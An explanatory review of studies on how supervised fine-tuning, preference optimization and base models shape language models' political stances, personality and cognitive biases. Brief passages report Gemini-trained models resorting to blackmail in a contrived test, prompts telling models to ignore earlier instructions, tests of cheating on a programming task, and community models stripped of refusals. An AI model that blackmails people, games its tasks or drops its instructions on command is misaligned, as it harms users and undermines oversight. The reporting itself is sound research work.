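The test questions came from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts written by people in 75 countries. Bhatia and colleagues grouped the prompts by subject, picked 11 contested topics, such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty, and chose 50 questions on each. At every checkpoint, the model wrote five answers to each of the 550 questions. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Answers that avoided the question counted as neutral. The researchers averaged the probabilities GPT-4o gave to each label over all the answers on a topic, which produced three numbers that add up to 1, such as 0.3 support, 0.6 neutral and 0.1 oppose.

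Two authors checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o's labels on 92 percent of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o for 93 percent of 25,000 answers.

Bhatia and colleagues describe how a share moves during a training stage with two numbers:

drift magnitude = share at the end of the stage − share at the start

drift time = training steps until the share nears its extreme ÷ all training steps in the stage

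The extreme is the highest or lowest share reached during the stage, and "near" means within the extreme's 95 percent confidence interval. The three drift magnitudes for a topic add up to zero, since a model can't become more supportive without becoming less neutral or less opposed. Drift time is useful only when the magnitude is large, because a share that hardly moves is near its extreme from the start and so has a low drift time.

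### What SFT did

Bhatia and colleagues compared two SFT datasets. WildChat contains conversations between people and GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Alpaca contains instructions and answers that another OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written examples.

The two datasets had different effects on the same base. After training on WildChat, the 3-billion-parameter Llama's neutral share on immigration rose by 0.38. After training on Alpaca, it rose by only 0.01 while support rose by 0.15, so opposition must have fallen by about 0.16.

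The WildChat change was complete by the first saved checkpoint, about 9 percent of the way through training, after 500 steps and 64,000 conversations. It may have happened sooner. Training length can't explain the difference between the WildChat and Alpaca runs. The WildChat run was more than five times as long, but its effect appeared within 500 steps, and the Alpaca run lasted nearly 1,100.

The stances in the training data are a better explanation. Bhatia and colleagues searched both datasets for examples similar to their test questions and had GPT-4o classify their stances. It rated 72.3 percent of the WildChat examples as neutral and 67 percent of the Alpaca examples as supportive. Each model had moved towards the most common stance in its data, although nobody designed either dataset to teach political opinions.

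However, a model that declines to discuss immigration would receive the same "neutral" score as one that fairly sets out both sides. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62 percent resembled refusals and 38 percent gave a balanced discussion. Much of what the model learned from WildChat was therefore probably GPT-3.5's reluctance to answer.

### What preference optimization did

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the SFT models on two widely used collections of answer pairs, with one answer in each marked as chosen and the other as rejected. UltraFeedback has about 61,000 pairs, based on ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. HH-RLHF has pairs that people compared for helpfulness and harmlessness.

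They used three algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a reward model on the pairs, then trains the language model to favor its own answers that score well, with a penalty for moving away from the SFT model. DPO works directly on the pairs, making the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely than under the SFT model. Simple preference optimization (SimPO) also works directly on the pairs, but it doesn't use the SFT model as a reference. It compares the two answers' average probability per token and aims to put the chosen answer ahead by a fixed margin.

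The table shows how UltraFeedback changed the three shares, apparently for the small Llama after SFT on WildChat.

| Change in support / neutral / oppose | Abortion | Immigration | Climate action |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.05 / −0.05 / +0.01 | +0.11 / −0.10 / 0.00 | +0.20 / −0.18 / −0.01 |
| DPO | +0.07 / −0.13 / +0.06 | +0.02 / −0.12 / +0.10 | +0.01 / −0.10 / +0.10 |
| SimPO | +0.11 / −0.10 / 0.00 | +0.18 / −0.17 / −0.01 | +0.27 / −0.24 / −0.03 |

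Bhatia and colleagues call these changes minimal, which is fair for abortion but not for the other two topics. SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27, and the choice of test questions is unlikely to explain a change of that size. With 50 questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.10 even if the answers varied as much as possible between questions.

The changes are also large compared with those from SFT. On immigration, SimPO lowered the neutral share by 0.17, nearly half of what SFT on WildChat had added. It raised support by 0.18, slightly more than the 0.15 from SFT on Alpaca in the same base model. SFT clearly had a bigger effect than any of the three algorithms when it used WildChat, but not when it used Alpaca.

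All nine results moved away from neutral answers. Raters who value helpfulness probably mark down answers that avoid the question, so training may have taught the model to decline less often. That would change the measured stance without changing any opinion. On HH-RLHF, where harmlessness also counted, stances on abortion stayed close to what they were after SFT.

### The value gap

Bhatia and colleagues suggest that ordinary preference data has little effect on stance because the two answers in a pair usually take the same position. They call the difference between the two positions the *value gap*, and measure it as a distance:

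value gap = √(sum over the three stances of (share in chosen answer − share in rejected answer)²)

In most UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF pairs, the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers was very small, and the answers differed mainly in length, tone and writing style. In an invented example of a small gap, the chosen answer scores 0.7 support and 0.3 neutral, the rejected answer scores 0.6 support and 0.4 neutral, and the gap is 0.14. If one answer instead scores 0.9 support and 0.1 neutral, and the other scores 0.9 oppose and 0.1 neutral, the gap is 1.27.

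To test this explanation, the researchers made new pairs with a wide gap between the two answers. They took 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics and had a large Qwen model write one answer in favour of each topic and one against. The supporting answer was always the chosen one in one version of the data and always the rejected one in the other.

The next table averages the paper's results over all 11 topics. Each figure is the change in the share of the stance that the training favoured.

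| SFT model | Favoured stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, WildChat | Support | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3B, WildChat | Oppose | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3 4B, WildChat | Support | −0.02 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3 4B, WildChat | Oppose | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.00 |

The DPO results fit the value-gap explanation well. DPO on UltraFeedback raised the small Llama's support for immigration by 0.02. DPO on the new pairs raised support by 0.53 or opposition by 0.46, depending on which answers were marked as preferred.

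The results for the other two algorithms fit less well. PPO raised support on all three topics more with UltraFeedback than with pairs written to promote support. SimPO did the same on immigration and climate, but not on abortion. The UltraFeedback runs had over six times as many updates, which may partly explain this. Still, a small value gap can't be why PPO had so little effect on the WildChat models, since widening the gap didn't increase the effect.

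Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) provide better evidence in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that preference training can change values when the data consistently favours one side. Their questions describe everyday decisions with two reasonable options, such as one that reflects individualism and one that reflects collectivism. They trained models to prefer one side using SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which includes PPO. All three methods made that side the model's usual choice. The preference carried over to new areas of life, such as work and family, and to answers in the model's own words. With further training, the models also became worse at following instructions to take the other side.

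### Why the algorithms differed

Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty for moving away from the SFT model, and stances did change more when they weakened the penalty. PPO is also limited because it can only strengthen answers that the model already writes. A model that has learned to avoid questions about immigration will seldom argue against immigration, so the reward model has few such answers to reward. Dierking and colleagues avoided this limitation in their RLHF experiments on multiple-choice questions by calculating the reward for both options directly, rather than only for the one the model chose.

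Results from the Alpaca-trained models also suggest that PPO's effect depends on the starting model. When the data favoured opposition, PPO raised the average opposing share by 0.36, more than DPO's 0.27. These models already tended to take positions, so they may have produced more answers that PPO could reinforce. The paper prints the same drift magnitudes for the Alpaca-trained Llama and Qwen models, so one set is probably a copying error. Whichever model the figures belong to, they contradict the general claim that PPO preserves the values learned in SFT.

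Bhatia and colleagues argue that DPO strengthens a stance the model already holds but only partly instils one it doesn't. In the table above, this is true of Qwen, where support rose about twice as much as opposition, but not of Llama, whose opposing share on abortion rose by 0.90, almost a complete reversal. Changes in share alone can't test the claim, because a stance that is already common has less room to grow, but a rise of 0.90 is clearly more than partial.

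The researchers attribute SimPO's smaller effect to its fixed margin, because there is little left to learn once the chosen answer leads by enough. If that were the main reason, a wider margin should have produced larger changes in stance, but the results hardly changed across the range of margins they tried.

A simpler explanation is that DPO's lead may result largely from its higher learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Bhatia and colleagues followed published recommendations for each algorithm, and these gave DPO a learning rate 20 times as high as the one for PPO and SimPO. The experiment therefore compares three typical recipes and doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm.

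### Giving SFT and preference training the same data

SFT always came first in these experiments, so its large effect could be due to going first. A base model has no settled way of answering questions, so whichever stage first teaches it one might appear decisive. A fair comparison would use data expressing the same opinions in each stage and also test SFT as a later stage.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, did both. They took multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, usually give different answers. They then made 11 sets of training data in which the first group's answers made up 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 percent. They measured a model's leaning as follows:

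agreement = answers matching group 1 ÷ answers matching either group

A score of 0.5 means the model sides with both groups equally often.

The researchers first used SFT to give eleven copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base different political leanings, with Democratic agreement scores from 0.00 to 0.99. They then trained each copy again on every mixture of Democratic and Republican data. A second round of SFT largely erased the original leaning, and every model became even-handed when the new data was between 40 and 60 percent Democratic. DPO preserved much more of the original leaning. Models trained on balanced data stayed close to it, and a strongly partisan model needed data that clearly favoured the other party to become even-handed. In some of the sequences that included GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, no mixture restored balance.

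SFT can overwrite a model's leaning even when it comes later, so its influence doesn't come only from going first. The other methods build on the leaning that is already there. Liu and colleagues suggest an explanation for GRPO's behavior that matches the one for PPO's. GRPO learns from differences in reward between the model's own answers, so it learns little when nearly all of those answers are the same.

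On questions that the training data covered, SFT also made the models lean further towards the majority opinion than the data did. This happened with all three base models and with additional seeds. Training paths that ended in DPO had a similarly strong effect, and two that ended in GRPO had a weaker one. When the models reasoned before answering, their leanings stayed much closer to the balance of opinion in the data.

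The first stage also affected how firmly a model held its final views. Liu and colleagues told models to ignore their earlier instructions and give the other party's answer. Among models that leaned Democratic after two stages, those that had been neutral after the first stage switched 39 percent of their answers, compared with 14 percent for those that had already leaned Democratic. Two models with the same measured values can therefore differ in how easily a user can get them to answer against those values.

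### Evidence from Gemini and Olmo

All the models in *Value Drifts* are small, with 8 billion weights or fewer. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026), an informal research update by Engels, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind, examined much larger ones. It compared the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had been through pretraining and Gemini's SFT but none of the later stages. Bhatia and colleagues cite the update as showing a similar pattern for safety.

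The SFT-only and released models scored much the same on tests covering ethical dilemmas, refusals of harmless and harmful requests, cheating on a programming task, and behaviour on 50,000 real user prompts. The result surprised the team, who warned against assuming that it applies to other companies' models.

The comparison shows that Gemini's later training added little to these particular behaviours. The team attributes the behaviours to pretraining and SFT together, but it published no scores for the pretrained models, so the comparison doesn't show how much SFT added. Readers of Google DeepMind's post raised this point, and one suggested that Gemini's safety training with reinforcement learning might be weak. If so, the result would reflect how one company trains its models, not a general limit on what later stages can do.

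A follow-up by the same Google DeepMind team complicates the idea that SFT is the source of a trait. The team trained the Gemini 3 Flash base on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data, changing only which model wrote the answers. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them, the trained model doubted that the year was 2026 and used blackmail in a contrived test, as Gemini models tend to do. With Olmo's original answers, these traits largely disappeared. Removing the prompts most relevant to the traits had almost no effect, but replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with Olmo's did.

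SFT can therefore pass on traits that another model acquired in a different way, such as through preference training. The neutral answers in WildChat are probably an example, since they came from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had already trained on human preferences.

Olmo 3 is a clearer exception to the claim that preference optimization leaves values unchanged. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels tracked the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model through training and found that safety-related values strengthened during SFT and weakened during DPO. The Olmo team's safety score for the same model hardly changed at the DPO stage. The two tests measure different things, and a model can keep refusing clearly harmful requests while giving less weight to caution in ordinary advice.

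None of these studies rules out an influence from pretraining. Bhatia and colleagues left that question for future work, and every trait they measured started from what the base model already contained. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that the effects of pretraining data on a model's later behaviour weakened during post-training but did not disappear.

### Stance and manner

Late preference training had a large effect on R1's scores in judged comparisons, and tuning for votes probably explains the experimental Maverick's effusive style. Both cases concern manner, which *Value Drifts* did not measure, so they need not conflict with its finding that preference optimization changes little. A short, dry answer in favour of immigration and a long, cheerful one with emojis would receive the same stance score.

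Much of the difference comes from the value gap, which is how far the chosen and rejected answers in a dataset differ in the positions they take. If the chosen answers are consistently longer and warmer but take the same positions as the rejected ones, training on them will make a model's answers longer and warmer without changing its positions. Leaderboard votes probably have a similar effect, since they tend to favor long, structured answers.

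Declining to take sides is partly a position and partly a habit of speech, and training that rewards direct answers can remove that habit. This may explain UltraFeedback's effect on immigration and climate. Stance scores also depend on how the judge interprets the topic. In one of the paper's experiments, DPO training on answers that opposed racism raised the small Llama's measured opposition to racism by 0.15, but it also raised its measured support by 0.18. The model probably did not become more racist. GPT-4o judged whether each answer "supports the given topic of racism", and it may have counted support for discussing or fighting racism as support for the topic.

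Stance is also a narrow measure of values. It records which side a model takes in a response of up to 256 tokens, but not its reasons, how it weighs competing concerns or what it does when carrying out a task. The finding that SFT sets a model's positions is well supported for opinions on public issues, but extending it to honesty or loyalty to the user is still a guess.

Developers can look for a value gap in preference data before they train on it. Sun and colleagues predicted how DPO would change Olmo's values by comparing the model's internal activity on the chosen and rejected answers in the data. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual changes.

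## Community fine-tunes of one open model

A single research team controlled every stage of training for the models in *Value Drifts*, but far more models come from volunteers and small companies. When a developer publishes the weights of a Llama, Mistral or Qwen model, anyone can train it further and share the result, usually on the website Hugging Face. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on the site and arranged them into family trees. Well-known fine-tunes include Hermes, which readily takes on roles; Dolphin, which seldom refuses requests; and the Allen Institute's Tülu. Many others specialise in role-play.

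Many people have trained the same starting weights on different data, sometimes with aims no large company would pursue. Anyone can test these *community fine-tunes*, so they could help show how post-training changes a model's character. But few of them can be compared cleanly, and researchers have given personality or value tests to only a handful at a time.

### Why the family trees are hard to use

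Many descendants of a base model descend from it through its chat version. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) examined 143 models in the Qwen2.5-7B family to see whether ancestry helps predict performance. The model with the most connections was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Alibaba's own chat version. A fine-tune of that model is its child, as R1 1776 is a child of R1, and not a sibling of models trained directly from the base.

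Other descendants are *merges*, which people make by averaging the weights of several models, so they have no single training recipe. Some models have also been modified by several developers in turn. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 7 percent of Hugging Face downloads to models with at least two rounds of derivation. Its researchers recruited four people to look up facts such as whether a model's training data was public, because the models' pages often omitted them.

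There are also fewer different models than releases. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 original models with their refusals removed, each repackaged 2.4 times on average.

Makers also choose which models to release. Someone who trains ten versions may upload only the most striking one, so the published models probably differ more than a random sample of training runs would. Rankings can bias this choice. The maintainer of a popular community leaderboard, replying to Animus777 in *Intelligent vs Uncensored*, explained that nearly all of its questions test how uncensored a model is. A high rank there is weak evidence about the rest of a model's character.

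Even the files distributed with a model's weights can distort a comparison. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) found that a modified Gemma model came with an outdated chat template, which garbled the system prompt. Fafuła discarded the results and repeated the run with the original template.

### Tests of existing descendants

La Cava and Tagarelli (2024), in *Open Models, Closed Minds?*, gave 12 open chat models a 44-item Big Five questionnaire and a 60-item test based on the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), which sorts people into 16 types. At a temperature near zero, most models scored as ENFJ, a type associated with teachers. The models differed much more when the researchers told them to adopt each of the 16 types in turn, with 30 test runs per type.

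| Model | Listed base | Matched the requested type (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Mistral | 6 |
| NeuralChat 7B | Mistral | 58 |
| Dolphin 7B | Mistral | 65 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 2 | 6 |
| Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 | 6 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Llama 3 | 52 |
| Phi-3 Mini | Its own | 30 |
| Falcon 7B Instruct | Its own | 19 |
| Gemma 7B | Its own | 19 |

Mistral Instruct came out as ESFJ whichever of the 16 personality types the researchers requested, so it matched only one type, or 6 percent. NeuralChat and Dolphin matched more than half. If all three models started from the same Mistral 7B weights, as seems likely, the difference came from later training. But the "listed base" in the paper is an architecture, which doesn't guarantee shared weights. For example, the paper lists Mixtral under Mistral, although Mixtral is more than six times as large.

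Raising the temperature to 0.7 increased Vicuna's neuroticism score by 35 percent and the number of MBTI types in Falcon's results from two to twelve.

Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, compared the Llama 2 7B base with Tülu 2, a documented fine-tune of it, after SFT and again after DPO. Their test, TRAIT, has 8,000 everyday scenarios. In one, a person walks to clear their mind, but inviting friends makes the walk social instead of peaceful. Two of the four suggested actions fit an extravert and two an introvert. The researchers calculated scores from the probabilities each model gave to the options, averaged over two orderings.

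| Change in score | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | +22.9 | +0.6 |
| Conscientiousness | +10.4 | −0.8 |
| Extraversion | −22.9 | +1.6 |
| Neuroticism | −16.5 | +2.7 |
| Openness | −8.2 | −0.1 |
| Psychopathy | −49.8 | −1.4 |
| Machiavellianism | −35.4 | +0.6 |
| Narcissism | −37.7 | +0.2 |

Nearly all the change happened in SFT. To find out why, Lee and colleagues used a classifier to label the training data as high or low in each trait. For seven of the eight traits, the model changed in the direction of the imbalance in the SFT data. The DPO data, UltraFeedback, was almost evenly balanced, which fits the value-gap explanation.

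The SFT figures may overstate how much personality changed. The paper reports an average fall of 81.1 percent in the last three traits, which implies that the base model scored about 50 on them, the same as random choice. SFT may have taught a model with no consistent preference to choose consistently, rather than making a manipulative model less manipulative.

The published evidence on Hermes is mostly descriptive. According to the *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (2024), the largest version does not necessarily act as a helpful assistant when its system prompt is empty. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) describes the model as staying in character with fewer disclaimers than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1. Both reports come from the models' developers, and neither gives trait scores.

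### Comparing descendants with unrelated models

A spread of scores among descendants means little without a yardstick. A useful one is the spread among models built on different bases, measured with the same test:

relative spread = standard deviation among descendants of one base ÷ standard deviation among models from different bases

In La Cava and Tagarelli's results, the standard deviation in role-following is 32 percentage points across the three Mistral 7B models and 17 across the six developers' own chat models in the table, each of which has a different base. The ratio of the two, the relative spread, is about 1.9, so later training can change role-following at least as much as switching to another company's model does. The relative spread for the two Llama 2 models is zero. Each base has only two or three models, so adding one more could change either figure greatly.

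A small relative spread is also harder to interpret than a large one. The base model may have determined the trait, or the fine-tuners may have used similar data, since many public datasets contain answers from the same few commercial models.

Unrelated models can be very similar too. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models on ten political traits in role-played scenarios. On a 20-point scale, the models' scores for most traits had a standard deviation of only 0.69 to 1.27. The exception was moral certainty, at 2.12, with Grok scoring 17.87 and Claude 10.04. If several models built on one Llama base all scored high on egalitarianism, their shared base would be a poor explanation, because models built on other bases also score high.

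The yardstick works only if scores differ more between models than between repeated tests of one model. Kocielnik and colleagues checked this by calculating the share of the total variation in scores that came from differences between models. A share near 1 means the scores mostly reflect which model was tested, and a share near 0 means prompts and other conditions matter more. Using a second instrument is also wise, because *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) found that the ranking of a model's traits can change with how they are measured.

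*Evaluating Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2025) compares Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B as members of one family, but these are separate releases with different weights.

A study would settle the matter if it gave the same character test to many community models with a known common base, known training data and known run-to-run variation. Nobody appears to have published one. The 143 Qwen models, for example, have benchmark scores but no trait scores.

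### Eleven variants of one Llama base

In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) started from the same base model, Llama 3 8B, and continued its pretraining on 11 combinations of texts, with about 69 million tokens from each source. The "Legal Analyst" model, for instance, was trained on court opinions, and the "Health Advisor" on medical papers and Wikipedia. This was ordinary text prediction, not post-training, so the experiment tests whether the training text alone changes a model's answers to a personality questionnaire.

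The changes were small. On a thousand-item questionnaire scored from 1 to 5, the variants' averages spanned 0.53 points for conscientiousness, 0.50 for openness, 0.40 for neuroticism, 0.28 for agreeableness and 0.25 for extraversion. With about 200 items per trait and a typical standard deviation of 1.3, each average has a standard error of about 0.09. The averages of eleven identical models answering independently would span about 0.29 points by chance, so the differences in agreeableness and extraversion could be noise.

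All the averages were also close to the midpoint of 3. Choosing among the five options at random would give an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The original base had averages of 3.07 to 3.33 and standard deviations of 1.32 to 1.44, so its questionnaire profile is hard to distinguish from random answers. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado found the same problem with political tests, which base models often answered incoherently.

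Wang and colleagues then measured the language of each text collection, including its sentence length, variety of words and share of commands. They conclude that these features cause the traits, and that commands, for example, increase extraversion. But their own tables show a negative correlation, about −0.3, between the share of commands and extraversion across the 11 variants. The mathematics variant was trained on text with by far the highest share of commands, yet it scored 2.99 on extraversion, slightly below average.

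The paper's account of conscientiousness is more plausible, but it relies on three variants trained on long sentences. The two whose training texts had a more repetitive vocabulary scored 3.30 and 3.46, and the one whose texts had the most varied vocabulary scored 2.93. The texts also differed in subject. To isolate the effect of grammar, researchers would need to rewrite the same texts with more or fewer commands and train on both versions.

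### Training a trait on purpose

In an early attempt to train chosen traits, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BIG5-CHAT*, built a dataset of 100,000 dialogues. They first fine-tuned specialist models on 846,304 Facebook posts whose authors had Big Five scores. A general model and a specialist then wrote each reply together, using the following score for every possible next token:

combined score = general model's score + 0.5 × specialist's score

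The dialogues cover 10,000 social situations, with a high and a low version of each of the five traits for every situation. The researchers trained Llama 3 Instruct models on these dialogues with SFT or DPO.

After SFT, the 70B model averaged 5.0 on a Big Five questionnaire when told to show a high level of a trait and 1.3 when told to show a low level. With instructions alone, it averaged 5.0 and 1.6. The trained models still received the name and level of the trait in their prompts, so the experiment measures how well a model acts out a requested trait, not whether training gave it that trait.

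Performance could also depend on the questionnaire. When told to be low in neuroticism, the DPO-trained 8B model scored 1.1 on one questionnaire and 3.7 on another. On the second questionnaire, it scored 3.8 when told to be high in neuroticism, almost the same as when told to be low.

In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) asked whether training gives a model a personality or only makes its questionnaire answers more consistent. They trained five models, ranging from one with 2 billion weights to GPT-3.5, on 2,467 personal essays by people with known Big Five profiles. They used SFT on all five models, and also used DPO and ORPO, a preference-optimization method that needs no reference model, on the four open ones. Each preference pair had a chosen essay by a person with the target profile and a rejected essay by a person with a different profile.

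Fine-tuning reduced the variation in questionnaire answers by roughly 15 to 33 percent, but the trained models rarely reproduced the intended personality. Setting each trait either high or low gives 32 possible profiles. No trained model matched more than three of them, and random guessing would match one on average. Gemma 7B matched three profiles before fine-tuning, two after SFT, and one after either DPO or ORPO.

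This is a strict standard, since a model that got each trait right 70 percent of the time, independently, would match only about five of the 32 profiles. Even so, most of the trained models did no better than chance. The lower variation, measured across the 32 profiles, may not be entirely an improvement, because part of it could mean that the models responded less to the profile in the prompt. The researchers also trained each configuration only once.

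### Whether trained traits change choices

*More Than Just Style*, by Liu and colleagues, gives better evidence that training can alter what a model does. Its models were trained to prefer either logic-guided or feeling-guided answers, and received no personality instructions in the main tests. When asked to recommend a film, the feeling-trained Llama 3.2 3B requested more information 74.8 percent of the time, compared with 5.9 percent for the logic-trained version. The logic-trained version accepted 39.0 percent of travel proposals, compared with 18.8 percent for the feeling-trained version. Both differences went in the same direction in all four models tested.

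Lost ability is an unlikely explanation. Across three benchmarks, 22 of the 24 changes in accuracy were smaller than 1.2 percentage points.

The researchers also instructed the trained models to behave in the opposite way. In 73.9 percent of 138 comparisons, the model's choices still differed from the original model's in the same direction as before, though this measure counts even a small remaining difference. In the gambling task with two machines, training had opened a gap of 43 points between the feeling-trained Llama and its parent, which shrank to 12.3 points when both were told to decide logically. In a task with risky lotteries, the instruction reversed the effect of training.

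A questionnaire would have given a misleading picture of these models. One model chose the feeling-guided option for 47.8 percent of the items before training, 56.5 percent after training and 95.7 percent when prompted to favour feeling. Training hardly changed its answers, although the same kind of training had large effects on choices.

Training or editing for one purpose can also change unrelated decisions. Fafuła compared two official models, from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3 families, with versions whose weights a community developer had edited to remove refusals. Each model read the same briefings and predicted whether 60 Polish shares would rise or fall, five times per share for each of 18 weeks. None of the models refused, but the edited Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than its parent, and the edited Qwen did so 7.4 points more often. On a scale from 0 to 1, stated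 confidence fell very slightly in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen. Even when the same developer edits both models, a side effect on one parent doesn't reliably predict the effect on another.

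## One recipe applied to different base models

Comparing models built on one base shows what later training can change, but not how much the base contributes, because every model in the comparison has the same one. To find out, researchers give the same training to different bases. The results for Fafuła's edited models already suggested that the starting model matters, since one developer's edits affected Gemma and Qwen differently.

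Experiments with different base models seem to contradict each other. In one, models mostly kept their base model's reasoning errors, whichever dataset the researchers used. In another, three models from different companies ended up with very similar personalities after the same training.

### Two bases, two datasets, four models

If one model is base A trained on dataset 1 and another is base B trained on dataset 2, a difference between them could come from the bases or the data. *Cross-tuning* separates the two influences by training each base on each dataset. In this invented example, the score is the percentage of users' mistakes that a model agrees with.

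| Invented scores (%) | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base A | 40 | 50 | 45 |
| Base B | 60 | 74 | 67 |
| Average | 50 | 62 | |

base effect = average for base B − average for base A = 67 − 45 = 22

data effect = average for dataset 2 − average for dataset 1 = 62 − 50 = 12

interaction = (74 − 60) − (50 − 40) = 4

Switching from base A to base B raises the score by an average of 22 points, and switching from dataset 1 to dataset 2 raises it by an average of 12. The interaction measures how much the dataset's effect depends on the base. Switching to dataset 2 adds 14 points on base B and 10 on base A, so the interaction is 4 points.

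A large interaction between base and dataset makes the two averages misleading. If base A scored 40 with the first dataset and 60 with the second, and base B scored 60 and then 40, the average effects of base and dataset would both be zero. Yet switching from the first dataset to the second would raise base A's score by 20 points and lower base B's by 20.

### The origins of cognitive biases

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) introduced cross-tuning to study *cognitive biases*, systematic errors of judgment like those psychologists find in people. In the framing effect, for example, people may prefer a treatment with a 90 percent survival rate to one with a 10 percent mortality rate, although the two are equally good.

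To measure a bias, the researchers gave a model a neutral question and a second version containing something that should trigger the bias. For most biases, they calculated:

bias score = *k* × (neutral answer − triggered answer) ÷ the larger of the two answers

Scores range from −1 to 1, and *k* is either 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means an error in the usual human direction. In a test of anchoring, the tendency to be swayed by an irrelevant number, a manager decides what share of equipment to use for a new procedure. The triggering version begins with the question of whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74 percent. A model that answered 50 percent without this anchor and 60 percent with it would score 0.17.

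Itzhak and colleagues used two base models, OLMo-7B from the Allen Institute for AI and T5-11B from Google. OLMo's developers had fine-tuned it on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations with an assistant. T5's developers had used Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format. Itzhak and colleagues cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 to match the size of Tulu-2, then trained each base on each dataset three times, with different random seeds. They tested for 32 biases, 30 of them with 1,000 test cases each.

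The table applies the two-by-two arithmetic to four of the biases. The base effect is T5 minus OLMo, the data effect is Tulu-2 minus Flan, and the interaction is the data effect in T5 minus the data effect in OLMo.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan | Base effect | Data effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 | −0.38 | 0.04 | −0.03 |
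| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.24 | −0.09 |
| Mental accounting | −0.21 | 0.14 | 0.08 | −0.02 | 0.06 | −0.13 | 0.45 |

The framing effect was strong in OLMo and weak in T5 with either dataset. The base also determined the direction of belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Loss aversion, giving losses more weight than equal gains, appeared in both bases when they were trained on Tulu-2 and in neither when they were trained on Flan. For mental accounting, the habit of treating money differently according to arbitrary categories, Tulu-2 led to a lower score than Flan in OLMo but a higher one in T5. Runs with different seeds varied enough that this reversal may be due to chance.

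In the paper's published averages, the base effect is larger than the data effect for 18 of the 32 biases, smaller for 13 and equal for one. The base effect averages 0.10 and the data effect 0.07. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases, but these figures support the more modest claim that the base mattered somewhat more than the data overall, though either could matter more for a particular bias.

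### Grouping models by their biases

Itzhak and colleagues based their conclusion on the whole pattern of biases. They represented each model as a *vector*, a list of its 32 bias scores, and measured the distances between these lists. They then asked whether models lie closer to others with the same base or to others with the same training data. The *silhouette score* measures how well a grouping fits:

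silhouette = (average distance to the other group − average distance to its own group) ÷ the larger of the two distances

The researchers calculated this for every model and averaged the results. A score near 1 means the two groups are tight and well separated, and a score near 0 means the grouping explains almost nothing.

| Silhouette score | Grouped by base | Grouped by data | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
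| One score per bias | 0.104 | 0.028 | 0.014 |
| One score per scenario | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.006 |

The second row uses about 6,000 numbers per model because it keeps the test scenarios for each bias separate. In both rows, grouping the models by base fits better than grouping them by training data. A standard clustering algorithm, which used no labels, also divided the models by base, with two exceptions. The training data still had a detectable effect, as grouping by data fit significantly better than chance in the second row.

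All these scores are low. Using one score per bias, models with the same base were on average 1.18 units apart and models with different bases were 1.33 apart, so those sharing a base were only about 11 percent closer. Differences between seeds spread out the models in every group, which partly explains the low scores. Even so, someone who knew only a model's base could predict little of its detailed pattern of biases.

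The experiment may also exaggerate the role of pretraining, because its "base effect" includes every difference between OLMo and T5, not just their pretraining text. T5 has 11 billion weights and OLMo has 7 billion. T5 processes the prompt with one part of its network and generates the answer with another, while OLMo uses a single network for both. The fine-tuning settings also differed, since the researchers kept close to each developer's original settings. T5 was fine-tuned for about 16,000 steps of 64 examples each, and OLMo for 5,500 steps of 128.

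On the other hand, the data might have had a larger influence if the models had been fully fine-tuned. To save computing power, Itzhak and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. This often produced weaker biases than the developers' full fine-tuning. The original Flan-trained T5 scored 0.50 for belief bias on valid arguments and 0.86 for status-quo bias, whereas the LoRA versions averaged 0.10 and 0.19.

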